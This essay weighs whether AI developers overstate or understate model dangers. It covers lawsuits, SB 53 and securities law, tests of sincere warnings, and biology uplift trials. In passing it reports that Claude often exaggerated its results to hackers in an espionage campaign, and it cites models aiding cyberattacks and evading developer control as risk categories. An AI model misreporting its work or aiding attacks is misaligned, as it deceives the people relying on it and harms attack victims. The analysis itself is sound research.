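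California is seeking up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, the maximum penalty would be at least $265,000. If it counted a million users who each relied on a misleading statement, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter more than the penalties.

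### A lawsuit built on executives' warnings

Four days before California's suit, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own statements that their technology might someday destroy humanity.

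The nonprofits rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as Bonta. They name five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court has ruled on the theory, and a judge may well decide that a forecast of catastrophe does not make a business practice illegal.

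But courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it. If the companies in this suit stand by their warnings, they support the plaintiffs' account of the danger, but dismissing the warnings as speculation would support the critics who called them hype. The companies can still argue that the risks are real and that safeguards, or laws passed by Congress, are a better answer than an injunction. The chatbot subscribers' antitrust suit also relies on executives' public statements, so a company's lawyers now have two reasons to want its leaders to say less.

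Saying less about AI's dangers would not necessarily have kept a company out of court. The nonprofits also sued Meta, whose chief executive has spoken about AI in much less alarming terms than Amodei.

### Penalties for false claims

The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls California's SB 53 the nation's first law regulating developers of frontier models. SB 53 comes closest to a ban on overstatement. It forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", which covers exaggeration as well as concealment. A second clause bars large developers from making false statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

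The law applies this ban only to catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something on a short list, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A company that exaggerated its model's ability to find ordinary software flaws might not be making a statement about catastrophic risk.

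SB 53 also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects testers who make an honest mistake and would probably protect most statements that a danger "cannot be ruled out". Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A fine this small adds very little to L, although the publicity around a state lawsuit could add much more.

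Securities law carries heavier penalties. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. A company might report that its model can break into well-defended banks, knowing that the targets were easy, and sell shares to investors who think it is far ahead of its rivals. Those investors could sue if the truth came out and the share price fell. If the claim appeared in the documents for a public offering, they would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Vague boasts carry less legal risk, because courts tend to treat them as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

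Regulators have used securities laws against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. Neither had claimed that its AI was dangerous. The same reasoning would apply to a danger claim that made investors overestimate a model, but a violation would be harder to prove if the company had presented the ability as a problem.

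US rules require a company to describe, in the risk factors section of its prospectus, what makes its shares risky. These warnings also give the company some legal protection, because investors who lose money will find it hard to complain about a risk they had read about. The company therefore has little reason to leave a danger out. It can also be sued for calling a risk hypothetical after it has happened, and a federal appeals court allowed suits against Alphabet and Facebook to proceed on that basis. After June, Anthropic could not safely have told investors only that a government might one day restrict its models.

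Investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, but few would sue because a disclosed risk turned out smaller than expected. This may help explain why Anthropic's prospectus in November sounded more alarming about automated research than its system card had the day before.

No court or regulator appears to have penalized an AI developer for overstating a danger, and the people hurt by a false alarm are often badly placed to sue. If Anthropic had deliberately exaggerated in the draft about Mythos that leaked in March, shareholders who sold their shares in security companies when prices fell afterward would have lost money. But they would probably have had no securities claim against Anthropic, because they were trading other companies' shares.

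## Tests for telling sincere precaution from strategic alarm

No court seems to have punished an AI developer for overstating a danger, so outsiders have to judge for themselves whether a company means its warning. They can't observe what its leaders believe, but they can ask what the company gave up by issuing the warning, who could check the evidence, whether the speaker held the same view before it was profitable, and whether experts with no stake agree. They can also compare the company's private and public statements, look at how close in time the warning was to a fundraising round, and ask whether the company's proposals would bind the company itself and whether it said what would end any restriction it imposed.

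A test is informative only if sincere and strategic companies would often get different results. Suppose half of all companies are sincere. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of strategic ones would pass a test, a pass raises the probability that a company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. If 60% of sincere companies and 20% of strategic ones would pass a harder test, a pass raises it to 75%. Failing either test lowers it to 33%, so even the easy test is informative about the few companies that fail it.

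### What the company gives up

A company that withholds a model it could have sold at a profit probably believes its own warning. The loss is evidence of belief only if the company chose it. Anthropic lost 18 days of Fable 5 sales in June 2026 because of a government directive, so that loss is not evidence of what it believed in April. OpenAI chose to pause training in August, which is better evidence, although the Hugging Face break-in would have forced some of the same security work.

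Outsiders rarely know how much a company loses, on balance, by withholding a model. A company that is short of computing power may lose little by withholding an expensive one. A sincere company can also have little to lose, as OpenAI did in 2019, when it had almost no customers.

Companies can also ask for rules that would hurt them. The best evidence of sincerity is a proposal with penalties that covers the company's own products and that it starts to follow before its rivals do. Asking for rules it already follows, or for a law that has no chance of passing, is much weaker evidence. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Dario Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. That criticism is fair for the common standards and the agreement with China, which would bind nobody until others joined,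 but less fair for the embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic promised to admit regardless of what others did, or for the June proposal, which would let the government stop Anthropic's releases. A sincere company may also refuse to be bound alone because it expects a less careful rival to take its place.

A company that restricts a model because of a danger should be able to say what would end the restriction. It might name a required score on a test of its safeguards, or promise to wait until software makers have fixed the flaws the model found. Observers can then check whether the company kept its word when a rival's launch gave it a reason to stop waiting. If it lifts the restriction without new evidence, they have some reason to think it was waiting for a good launch date. "When our safeguards are ready" is too vague to check. But honest testers don't always know in advance what would reassure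 them. In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss GPT-2 again in six months, and some of the evidence it later relied on came from experiments that nobody had designed yet.

### Who is able to prove the company wrong

A company that knows its claim is exaggerated will avoid giving the evidence to people who could show this. Such people need access to the evidence, the skill to find mistakes in it, and the freedom to publish what they find. The reporters who tried GPT-2 before its launch had access, but few of them could have judged how new the model was. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, had all three when Anthropic's project offered him access to Mythos, and he later called the hype "primarily marketing". His verdict counts against part of Anthropic's claim, but the offer counts in favor of the company's sincerity, because a company that expected to be embarrassed would have chosen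 someone friendlier.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how free an evaluator is to publish its findings. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is not a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic's wording, so it does not simply repeat the company's claims. But any evaluator that wants future access has a reason to soften its criticism.

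A company that can't safely publish the details of an unpatched flaw can still show them to a few qualified people and name those people, so that others can ask them what they thought.

### Scott Alexander's case for sincerity

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, makes the fullest argument that AI companies mean their warnings. Alexander responds to claims that the companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, distract the public from present harms, or get rules that shut out competitors. He calls all of these claims "clearly false" and argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

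Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey for outside opinion. It covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2023 Hinton left Google to warn the public, and Bengio turned to activism. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

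This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives no matching survey of company employees. His former insiders are also a selected group, since people who leave an AI company unworried seldom announce it. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

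Skeptics of AI warnings can have a stake too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the accounts that attack these warnings, though he grants that many well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. An observer who wants neutral experts therefore has to check the finances of both sides.

The survey asked about AI in general, which is a bigger limitation when judging a particular danger claim. An academic who sees a 10% chance of extinction hasn't necessarily looked at Anthropic's evidence about Chinese hackers. The most relevant experts are those who have examined the claim, such as the UK AI Security Institute's testers in the case of Mythos. Even their agreement is mainly evidence that the claim is true, and doesn't show why the company made it.

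### What Amodei and Altman said before they had companies

A person who warned about AI when they had nothing to gain probably meant it. Alexander's best example is a debate on October 27, 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, took part, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Alexander writes that the people who now lead AI companies were giving "the exact same warnings" then.

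Amodei took a much milder position in the debate. In the edited transcript from MIRI (2014), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that makes people smile by making them happy, until it becomes powerful enough to fill the world with smiley faces instead. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". According to a separate MIRI summary, he and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, found this kind of failure implausible. Amodei also suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs might first fail because they misunderstood the world. He thought people could inspect an AI's internal state, and could always shut it off as long as they were only asking it questions.

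Amodei did agree that an AI with a worthless or harmful goal was logically possible, and he expected other researchers to accept this once they heard it explained. The transcript shows that he took the subject seriously enough to spend much of a day on it when he had nothing to sell, but it doesn't show him predicting a catastrophe.

Alexander has better evidence from Amodei's time as an employee at OpenAI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Amodei said he worked mainly on safety, in a team that so far consisted of himself and one colleague. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He proposed something similar nine years later in "We Must Pace the Frontier", so it is hard to dismiss the essay as something he thought up for Anthropic's share sale.

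Dario Amodei still sounded calm in 2017. The blogger jefftk wrote in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) that Amodei thought the most valuable safety research would also help with present-day problems, and that researchers could work on it like any other part of machine learning. By September 2026 he feared that AI agents might take over the internet within a year. He may have become more worried as the models got better, which would be reasonable, but in that case his old statements are not evidence for the new forecast.

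Sam Altman's public statements moved the other way. In addition to his 2015 blog post, he said in June of that year that AI would probably bring about the end of the world, though there would be "great companies" before then. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the remark and traces what followed in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024). In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction. A reader commented that Altman seems to have used fear to get support for OpenAI, then dropped it once ignoring safety became more profitable. Lovely thinks Altman probably believed what he said in 2015. The record fits either account, and it also fits an honest change of mind.

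Even a perfectly consistent record would show only that a general fear is sincere. Amodei can be deeply afraid of losing control of AI while his company miscalculates how much of a cyberattack Claude carried out. A long-held fear could make such mistakes more likely, because someone who has expected bad news for a decade may check it less carefully when it comes. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false" and said the concerns go back decades. But he added that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products.

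### Whether the plots would be foolish

The events of 2026 support Alexander's claim that plotting to profit from fear would be a bad idea. Officials shut off Anthropic's best model, plaintiffs quoted executives' warnings in court, and politicians were hostile to the antitrust exemption the companies wanted.

In a related argument, Lovely says that if talk of extinction helped technology companies, the heads of the largest ones would have joined in. In 2024 most of them played down the risk instead. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had compared the technology to a microwave oven. This is evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy. It is less useful for judging Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell the most advanced models and have more to gain from a reputation for powerful technology than a company that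 sells chips or office software.

But companies do adopt bad plans, and Anthropic could not have known in April how the government would react in June. A company can also overstate a finding without planning to. An employee who writes "80–90% of the campaign" in a press summary, where the full report has "80–90% of tactical operations", may only want a shorter sentence. Alexander refutes a theory about why the companies talk about extinction, but most disputes about GPT-2, the espionage report and Mythos concern how accurately the companies described particular evidence.

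### Going public while warning of disaster

A warning that comes just before a company raises money may not have influenced the investors, although critics often point to the timing. Anthropic published its espionage report on November 13, 2025, five days before Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $15 billion in the company. Investors don't negotiate a deal of that size in five days, so the report can hardly have persuaded them.

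Leading AI companies raise money so often that almost any warning will come shortly before the company next raises money. Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares around the start of June 2026 and listed on November 19, so every warning it gave between those dates came before a share sale, whatever its motives.

Suppose a company is raising money in eight months of every year and publishes twelve warnings. If the timing of the warnings is unrelated to fundraising, about eight will fall in fundraising months. Ten or more would do so by chance 18% of the time, so ten would be only weak evidence of a connection. A document showing that executives moved a warning to suit investors would be far better evidence than any overlap in dates.

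Karpf makes a stronger objection about Amodei's priorities. He thinks Amodei believes what he says, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since "He is not worried enough to delay going public." In Karpf's account, Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market while Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

The usual reply is that a cautious company may think it has to stay in the race. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends this view against people who think such a company must "Stop Unilaterally" and "Raise Awareness". He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can stop together near the end and use their lead (six months, for example) to make the most advanced AI safe. A company with this plan needs vast amounts of computing power and can sell shares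 to pay for it, so fear of AI could itself be a reason to go public.

Others find this reasoning too convenient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says that Alexander's plan is functionally almost identical to the plan of people who openly want to race, because both plans involve speeding up now and promising to do good with the lead later.

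Buterin means this as a criticism of the plan, but it also limits what outsiders can learn from Anthropic's conduct. If a frightened company and a greedy one would both race and sell shares, outsiders can't tell from the share sale which kind Anthropic is. Karpf's objection does show that either Amodei's fear has not led him to put safety ahead of growth in any simple way, or he trusts his own company more than he fears the technology.

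The two kinds of company should behave differently later, when the cautious one is supposed to use its lead to slow down. On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Eadicicco reported a pause in general releases. This is an early sign in the company's favor, but a company can stop releasing models and still keep building them.

### What insiders say

People have less reason to perform for customers or regulators when they speak in private. Lovely asked an employee of a leading AI company whether the founders took the risk of extinction seriously. The employee had discussed it with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and usually found the concern genuine.

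Private records can also show that colleagues disagreed. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley outlined to executives how a coalition of AI labs might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. He recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how to raise more money and win.

Such records reach the public selectively, often through lawsuits or people who have fallen out. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos in which Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, among others, collected alleged deceptions by Altman. The memos are a reason to check Altman's statements carefully, but both men later founded competing companies.

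Jacob Coxon had inside knowledge and made a personal sacrifice when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years in AI research, first at OpenAI, and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he thought neither company was acting responsibly.

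Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, but the kind of slowdown he wanted could easily have reduced its value.

Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he believed the danger was real, and fairly good evidence that his colleagues did. It provides little evidence about whether Anthropic reports its findings accurately. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do in the future. Serazio counts Coxon's warning as part of the industry's sales pitch whether or not Coxon intended it, so that criticism is about the warning's effect.

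According to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), Anthropic's alignment lead echoed the researcher's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful AI. That admission is hard to explain as salesmanship, since customers want a product its maker can control.

### The tests applied to four cases

| Test | GPT-2 (2019) | Espionage report (2025) | Mythos (2026) | Astra (2026) |
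|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost borne | Weak: few sales to lose, some goodwill lost | Weak: embarrassing, but no restriction on sales | Partial: sales delayed, but computing power was short | Strong: paused training and paid for extra monitoring |
| Evidence shared with possible critics | Late: full model public after nine months | Poor: no indicators or prompts published | Good: outside testers and software maintainers checked parts of it | Partial: detailed results, but few outsiders had full access |
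| View held before there was money in it | General fear only | General fear only | General fear only | General fear only |
| Agreement from experts with no stake | Mostly no | Divided | Yes on exploits, divided on finding flaws | Too little outside testing to judge |
| Private words match public ones | Later recollections fit | Unknown | Mostly: the leaked draft also mentioned high running costs | Apparently: OpenAI told the White House about the delay |
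| Distance from fundraising | Close: for-profit company announced the next month | Close: large investment announced five days later | Close: filed to sell shares about eight weeks later | Close: preparing to sell shares |
| Proposals that bind the speaker | Partial: followed the release norm it suggested | None | Partial: later proposed letting the government block releases | Partial: its own framework required safeguards |
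| Stated condition for lifting the restriction | Partial: a date for review | Does not apply | Vague: better safeguards | Fairly clear: work had to meet new security rules |

The cases differ most clearly in whether the developer shared its evidence. Anthropic made the espionage and Mythos claims within five months of each other, under the same leaders and with much the same commercial interests, but outsiders could test only the Mythos claim. Independent experts' opinions also differ from case to case, partly because experts can't agree with evidence they haven't seen. Astra stands out on cost, but OpenAI's safety framework accounts for Astra's good results on several rows, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

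Nearly every claim passes the test of long-held belief but fails the test of timing. Amodei's early views lead to the same result in three of the four cases, because he helped write the GPT-2 announcement and ran Anthropic when it made the claims about espionage and Mythos. The timing test has the same result in all four because the companies were nearly always raising money or about to.

The espionage report does badly on these tests partly because several of them assume that the company has restricted something. Admissions that hurt the company are a more useful sign of sincerity in a report about other people's crimes. Anthropic included some, such as the admission that Claude often exaggerated its results to the hackers.

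Companies can also learn to pass the easier tests. Quoting a founder's old interview or announcing a vague condition for release takes almost no effort. A company with a weak claim still takes a risk if it gives a hostile expert access to the model and lets him publish whatever he finds.

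## Whether developers overstate or understate danger more often

A company can be sincere both when it exaggerates a model's danger and when it assures the public that a dangerous model is harmless. To find out which mistake is more common, researchers would have to compare many such claims, regardless of motive, with the results of later independent tests.

### Measuring the error

One way to measure the error in a developer's claim is to subtract the later independent result from it. If a developer says its model triples a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task, and the model multiplies that chance by 1.4 in a later independent trial, the error is 3 − 1.4 = +1.6, an overstatement. If the developer had said the model made no difference (a multiple of 1), the error would be 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, an understatement.

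This measure relies on hindsight, so a company that honestly reports a poor test can have a large error even if it claimed no more than its evidence supported. But errors due to bad luck should overstate danger about as often as they understate it, so if most errors across many claims were in the same direction, that would still be evidence of bias.

Few danger claims contain a number. Anthropic's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, is whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. If a developer says a model meets this threshold because it multiplied success by 1.4 in a trial, an observer who takes "significantly" to mean at least a doubling will call the claim overstated, while one who takes it to mean any reliable improvement will call it accurate.

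People also check alarming claims more often than reassuring ones. Suppose a company makes 100 statements about danger. Ten overstate it by 2 points on some scale, 30 understate it by 1, and the rest are accurate. The average error is (20 − 30)/100 = −0.1, so the company slightly understates danger on average. Now suppose journalists and researchers check all ten overstatements, but only three of the understatements and seven of the accurate statements. The average error among those 20 is (20 − 3)/20 = +0.85, so the company appears to overstate danger regularly. GPT-2, the 2025 espionage report and Claude Mythos Preview all became well known because they were alarming, so they are a poor sample of what developers say.

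When a company says nothing about a model's danger, there is no claim to compare with test results. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), from July 2025, covered seven companies and listed only Anthropic as having reported an experiment comparing people who used a model with people who didn't. The list has "None" for OpenAI, which had published such a study of GPT-4 the year before, so it apparently covers only newer models. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, looked at eight companies for Epoch AI and found that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they tested for biological danger. Saying nothing about a harmless model doesn't understate its danger, but outsiders can't tell which of the unreported models are harmless.

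"We cannot rule it out" is also hard to score because it describes the company's uncertainty. Suppose a company says this whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Even if it judges the chances perfectly, as many as nine in ten of these models could be harmless. The statement is wrong only if the company already had evidence that settled the question.

### Assurances without enough evidence

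The best case that developers understate danger comes from their own reports on why their models were safe. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed such reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that most of the evidence in them did not support the companies' assurances. The models often scored well on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the companies seldom explained why those scores indicated safety.

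OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI noted that the model was nearing the top of the scale on the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, without saying what result would have led it to conclude otherwise. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not compare any of the scores with those of human experts. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of the professional-level hacking puzzles it was tested on. OpenAI judged that its models did not succeed often enough to be dangerous, but did not say what success rate would be.

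Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies' tests underestimated their models' capabilities because of weak elicitation. He gave three examples in which a different method produced a much higher score.

| Company and test | Company's score | Higher score | What was different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, some AI research tasks | 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.51 for the same model | METR ran the test |
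| Meta, a set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers used better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind, an AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind later counted several attempts instead of one |

On the first test, Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24, which was 0.03 more than Sonnet 3.6. METR's methods added 0.30, ten times that gain.

These examples don't show how common the problem was, because Stein-Perlman chose striking ones and said the public information was too limited for a systematic analysis. A low score also doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. He thought Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking skills, even though Meta's tests had not shown this.

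Ho and Berg examined some of the same reports and concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons. This is compatible with Stein-Perlman's finding, since a weak test can't prove either danger or safety. But before May 2025 the companies mostly used these tests to reassure people, so any unsupported conclusions tended to be too reassuring. Ho and Berg also mention developers' incentive to underreport danger.

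### The companies change their answer

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Within about three months OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also said their best models might have dangerous abilities in biology. All four said their safeguards prevented misuse.

The models were improving quickly, but some of the evidence was older than the warnings. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten that score, and Anthropic had released it under its ordinary protections. A high score on a written test doesn't show that a model can guide someone through the work, so Anthropic's decision may still have been right.

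A company that admits its model may be dangerous can still understate the risk by overrating its safeguards. In a second review that year, Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence for the filters that block dangerous answers, while Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its own. xAI claimed its security would stop a motivated criminal group from stealing its model's weights, which he considered very implausible. An independent tester checking claims like these would have to attack the safeguards as well as measure the model's capabilities.

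### Trials with people in biology

Biology is where outsiders can best compare claims with experiments, because researchers can give one group of people a model and another group only the internet. They call the improvement uplift and often express it as the first group's score divided by the second's.

Two such studies appeared in January 2024: OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* and *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest for the research organization RAND. Anthropic described the trial behind its stricter safeguards in the system card for Claude Opus 4. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reports the largest laboratory trial, which was conducted by the research group Active Site.

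| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students | Answer questions about five stages of making a biological threat, in up to five hours | 0.88 points higher out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students; neither difference was statistically significant |
| Mouton and colleagues, two models | 12 teams, eight of them with a model | Plan a biological attack | 0.12 points higher on a 9-point scale with one model and 0.56 lower with the other; neither was significant |
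| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, in up to two days | An average score of 63%, compared with 25% |
| Hong and colleagues, several models | 153 novices | Do harmless laboratory work that resembles the steps for making a virus, over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% |

OpenAI's summary of its result, "at most a mild uplift", was slightly too reassuring, since OpenAI also acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024) reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that critics objected to the study's statistical correction. Researchers who check many outcomes will find some differences by chance, so they often require stronger evidence for each one. With ten outcomes, they might lower the usual 5% cutoff to 0.5%. This prevents false alarms but makes a real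 danger easier to miss.

None of RAND's teams produced a viable plan. The teams used publicly available models, which sometimes refused to help, whereas OpenAI had given its biologists a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions. RAND's result is therefore better evidence of what the public could do with those products in 2023 than of how much help the models could have given without refusals.

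### Anthropic's trial and its own limits

Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its trial and had the consulting firm Deloitte grade the plans. Anthropic had calculated that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, just inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought this was too close to the limit to rule out danger.

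Chance could easily have put the score on the other side of the threshold. The control group averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If it had averaged 20%, the same Opus 4 score would have been a 3.15-fold uplift. Ho and Berg also found the upper limit odd, because five times 25% is 125%, which nobody could reach unless the scale went above 100%.

Other tests gave Anthropic more reason for caution. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, and the model passed Anthropic's danger threshold on one of two long virology tasks. But every participant in the trial, with or without Claude, made at least one critical mistake in the plan. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic called the safeguards precautionary and wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them. Ho and Berg thought the precaution was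 largely justified, although they didn't think the tests had demonstrated the danger.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, sounded more alarming than the system card. He said that someone could try to make a virus like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". He qualified this with "might", but the system card also reports that every plan contained a critical failure.

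### What happened in the laboratory

Anthropic ran a small laboratory study in 2024 with eight people doing basic procedures. It found no uplift, partly because the people without Claude also did surprisingly well, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The Active Site trial, which ran from June to August 2025, was much larger and harder. The people who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. The models included Opus 4 without the filters that block dangerous answers, so the trial is direct evidence about the model that Anthropic had warned about.

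Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core tasks. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

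The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, a trial with these completion rates would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. Outside experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, so companies were not the only ones who expected a larger effect.

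The trial was also not fully independent. Anthropic helped sponsor it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had one representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over the design. The result would suit a company that wanted to avoid expensive safeguards, but it was awkward for Anthropic, which had just introduced such safeguards.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only on computers. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available.

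Whether Anthropic's trial appears to overstate or understate the danger depends on which of these two studies it is compared with. The trial measured an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4. That is 1.11 above the laboratory estimate of 1.42, an overstatement, but 1.63 below the computer-based estimate of 4.16, an understatement. Neither comparison is quite fair, because Anthropic's participants wrote plans and the other groups did different work. The interval around the laboratory estimate also extends to 2.62, so it includes Anthropic's figure.

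The laboratory result is more relevant for judging the danger of an actual weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, similarly describes a large gap between designing a biological threat with AI's help and carrying out the design. Even the Active Site trial didn't measure all of that gap, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials.

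### Why an old null result doesn't clear a new model

The novices in the laboratory may have failed because they lacked practical skill, because the models gave them bad advice, or both. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. A model might, for example, recommend the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

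A model that gives better advice can help novices substantially even if an earlier model didn't help them at all. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of getting correct instructions from a model and a 20% chance of carrying out correct instructions, and so succeeds 8% of the time. If people with only the internet also succeed 8% of the time, a trial will show no uplift. A newer model that gives correct instructions 90% of the time would raise the success rate to 18%, even if the novice's practical skill stayed the same.

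Nobody can tell from the old conversations whether this would happen, because the participants never tried to follow the newer models' advice. They might have misunderstood it or failed at a later step. Even so, the finding by Rodriguez et al. weakens the argument that only a lack of practical skill stopped the novices.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that lack of laboratory experience is a poor defense, because the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic skills. They work at SecureBio, which also took part in the study of the conversations and builds biological tests that AI companies use. SecureBio has rare experience, but it also has a professional interest in people taking the danger seriously.

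Anthropic had made a similar argument about RAND's study in 2025, writing that models had become substantially better since late 2023. This is a reasonable objection to using an old result as reassurance. But if a company dismisses every null result as out of date, no trial can count against its warnings. To avoid this, it could say before a trial what result would lead it to relax its safeguards, and repeat the trial with newer models.

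### Company leaders' forecasts

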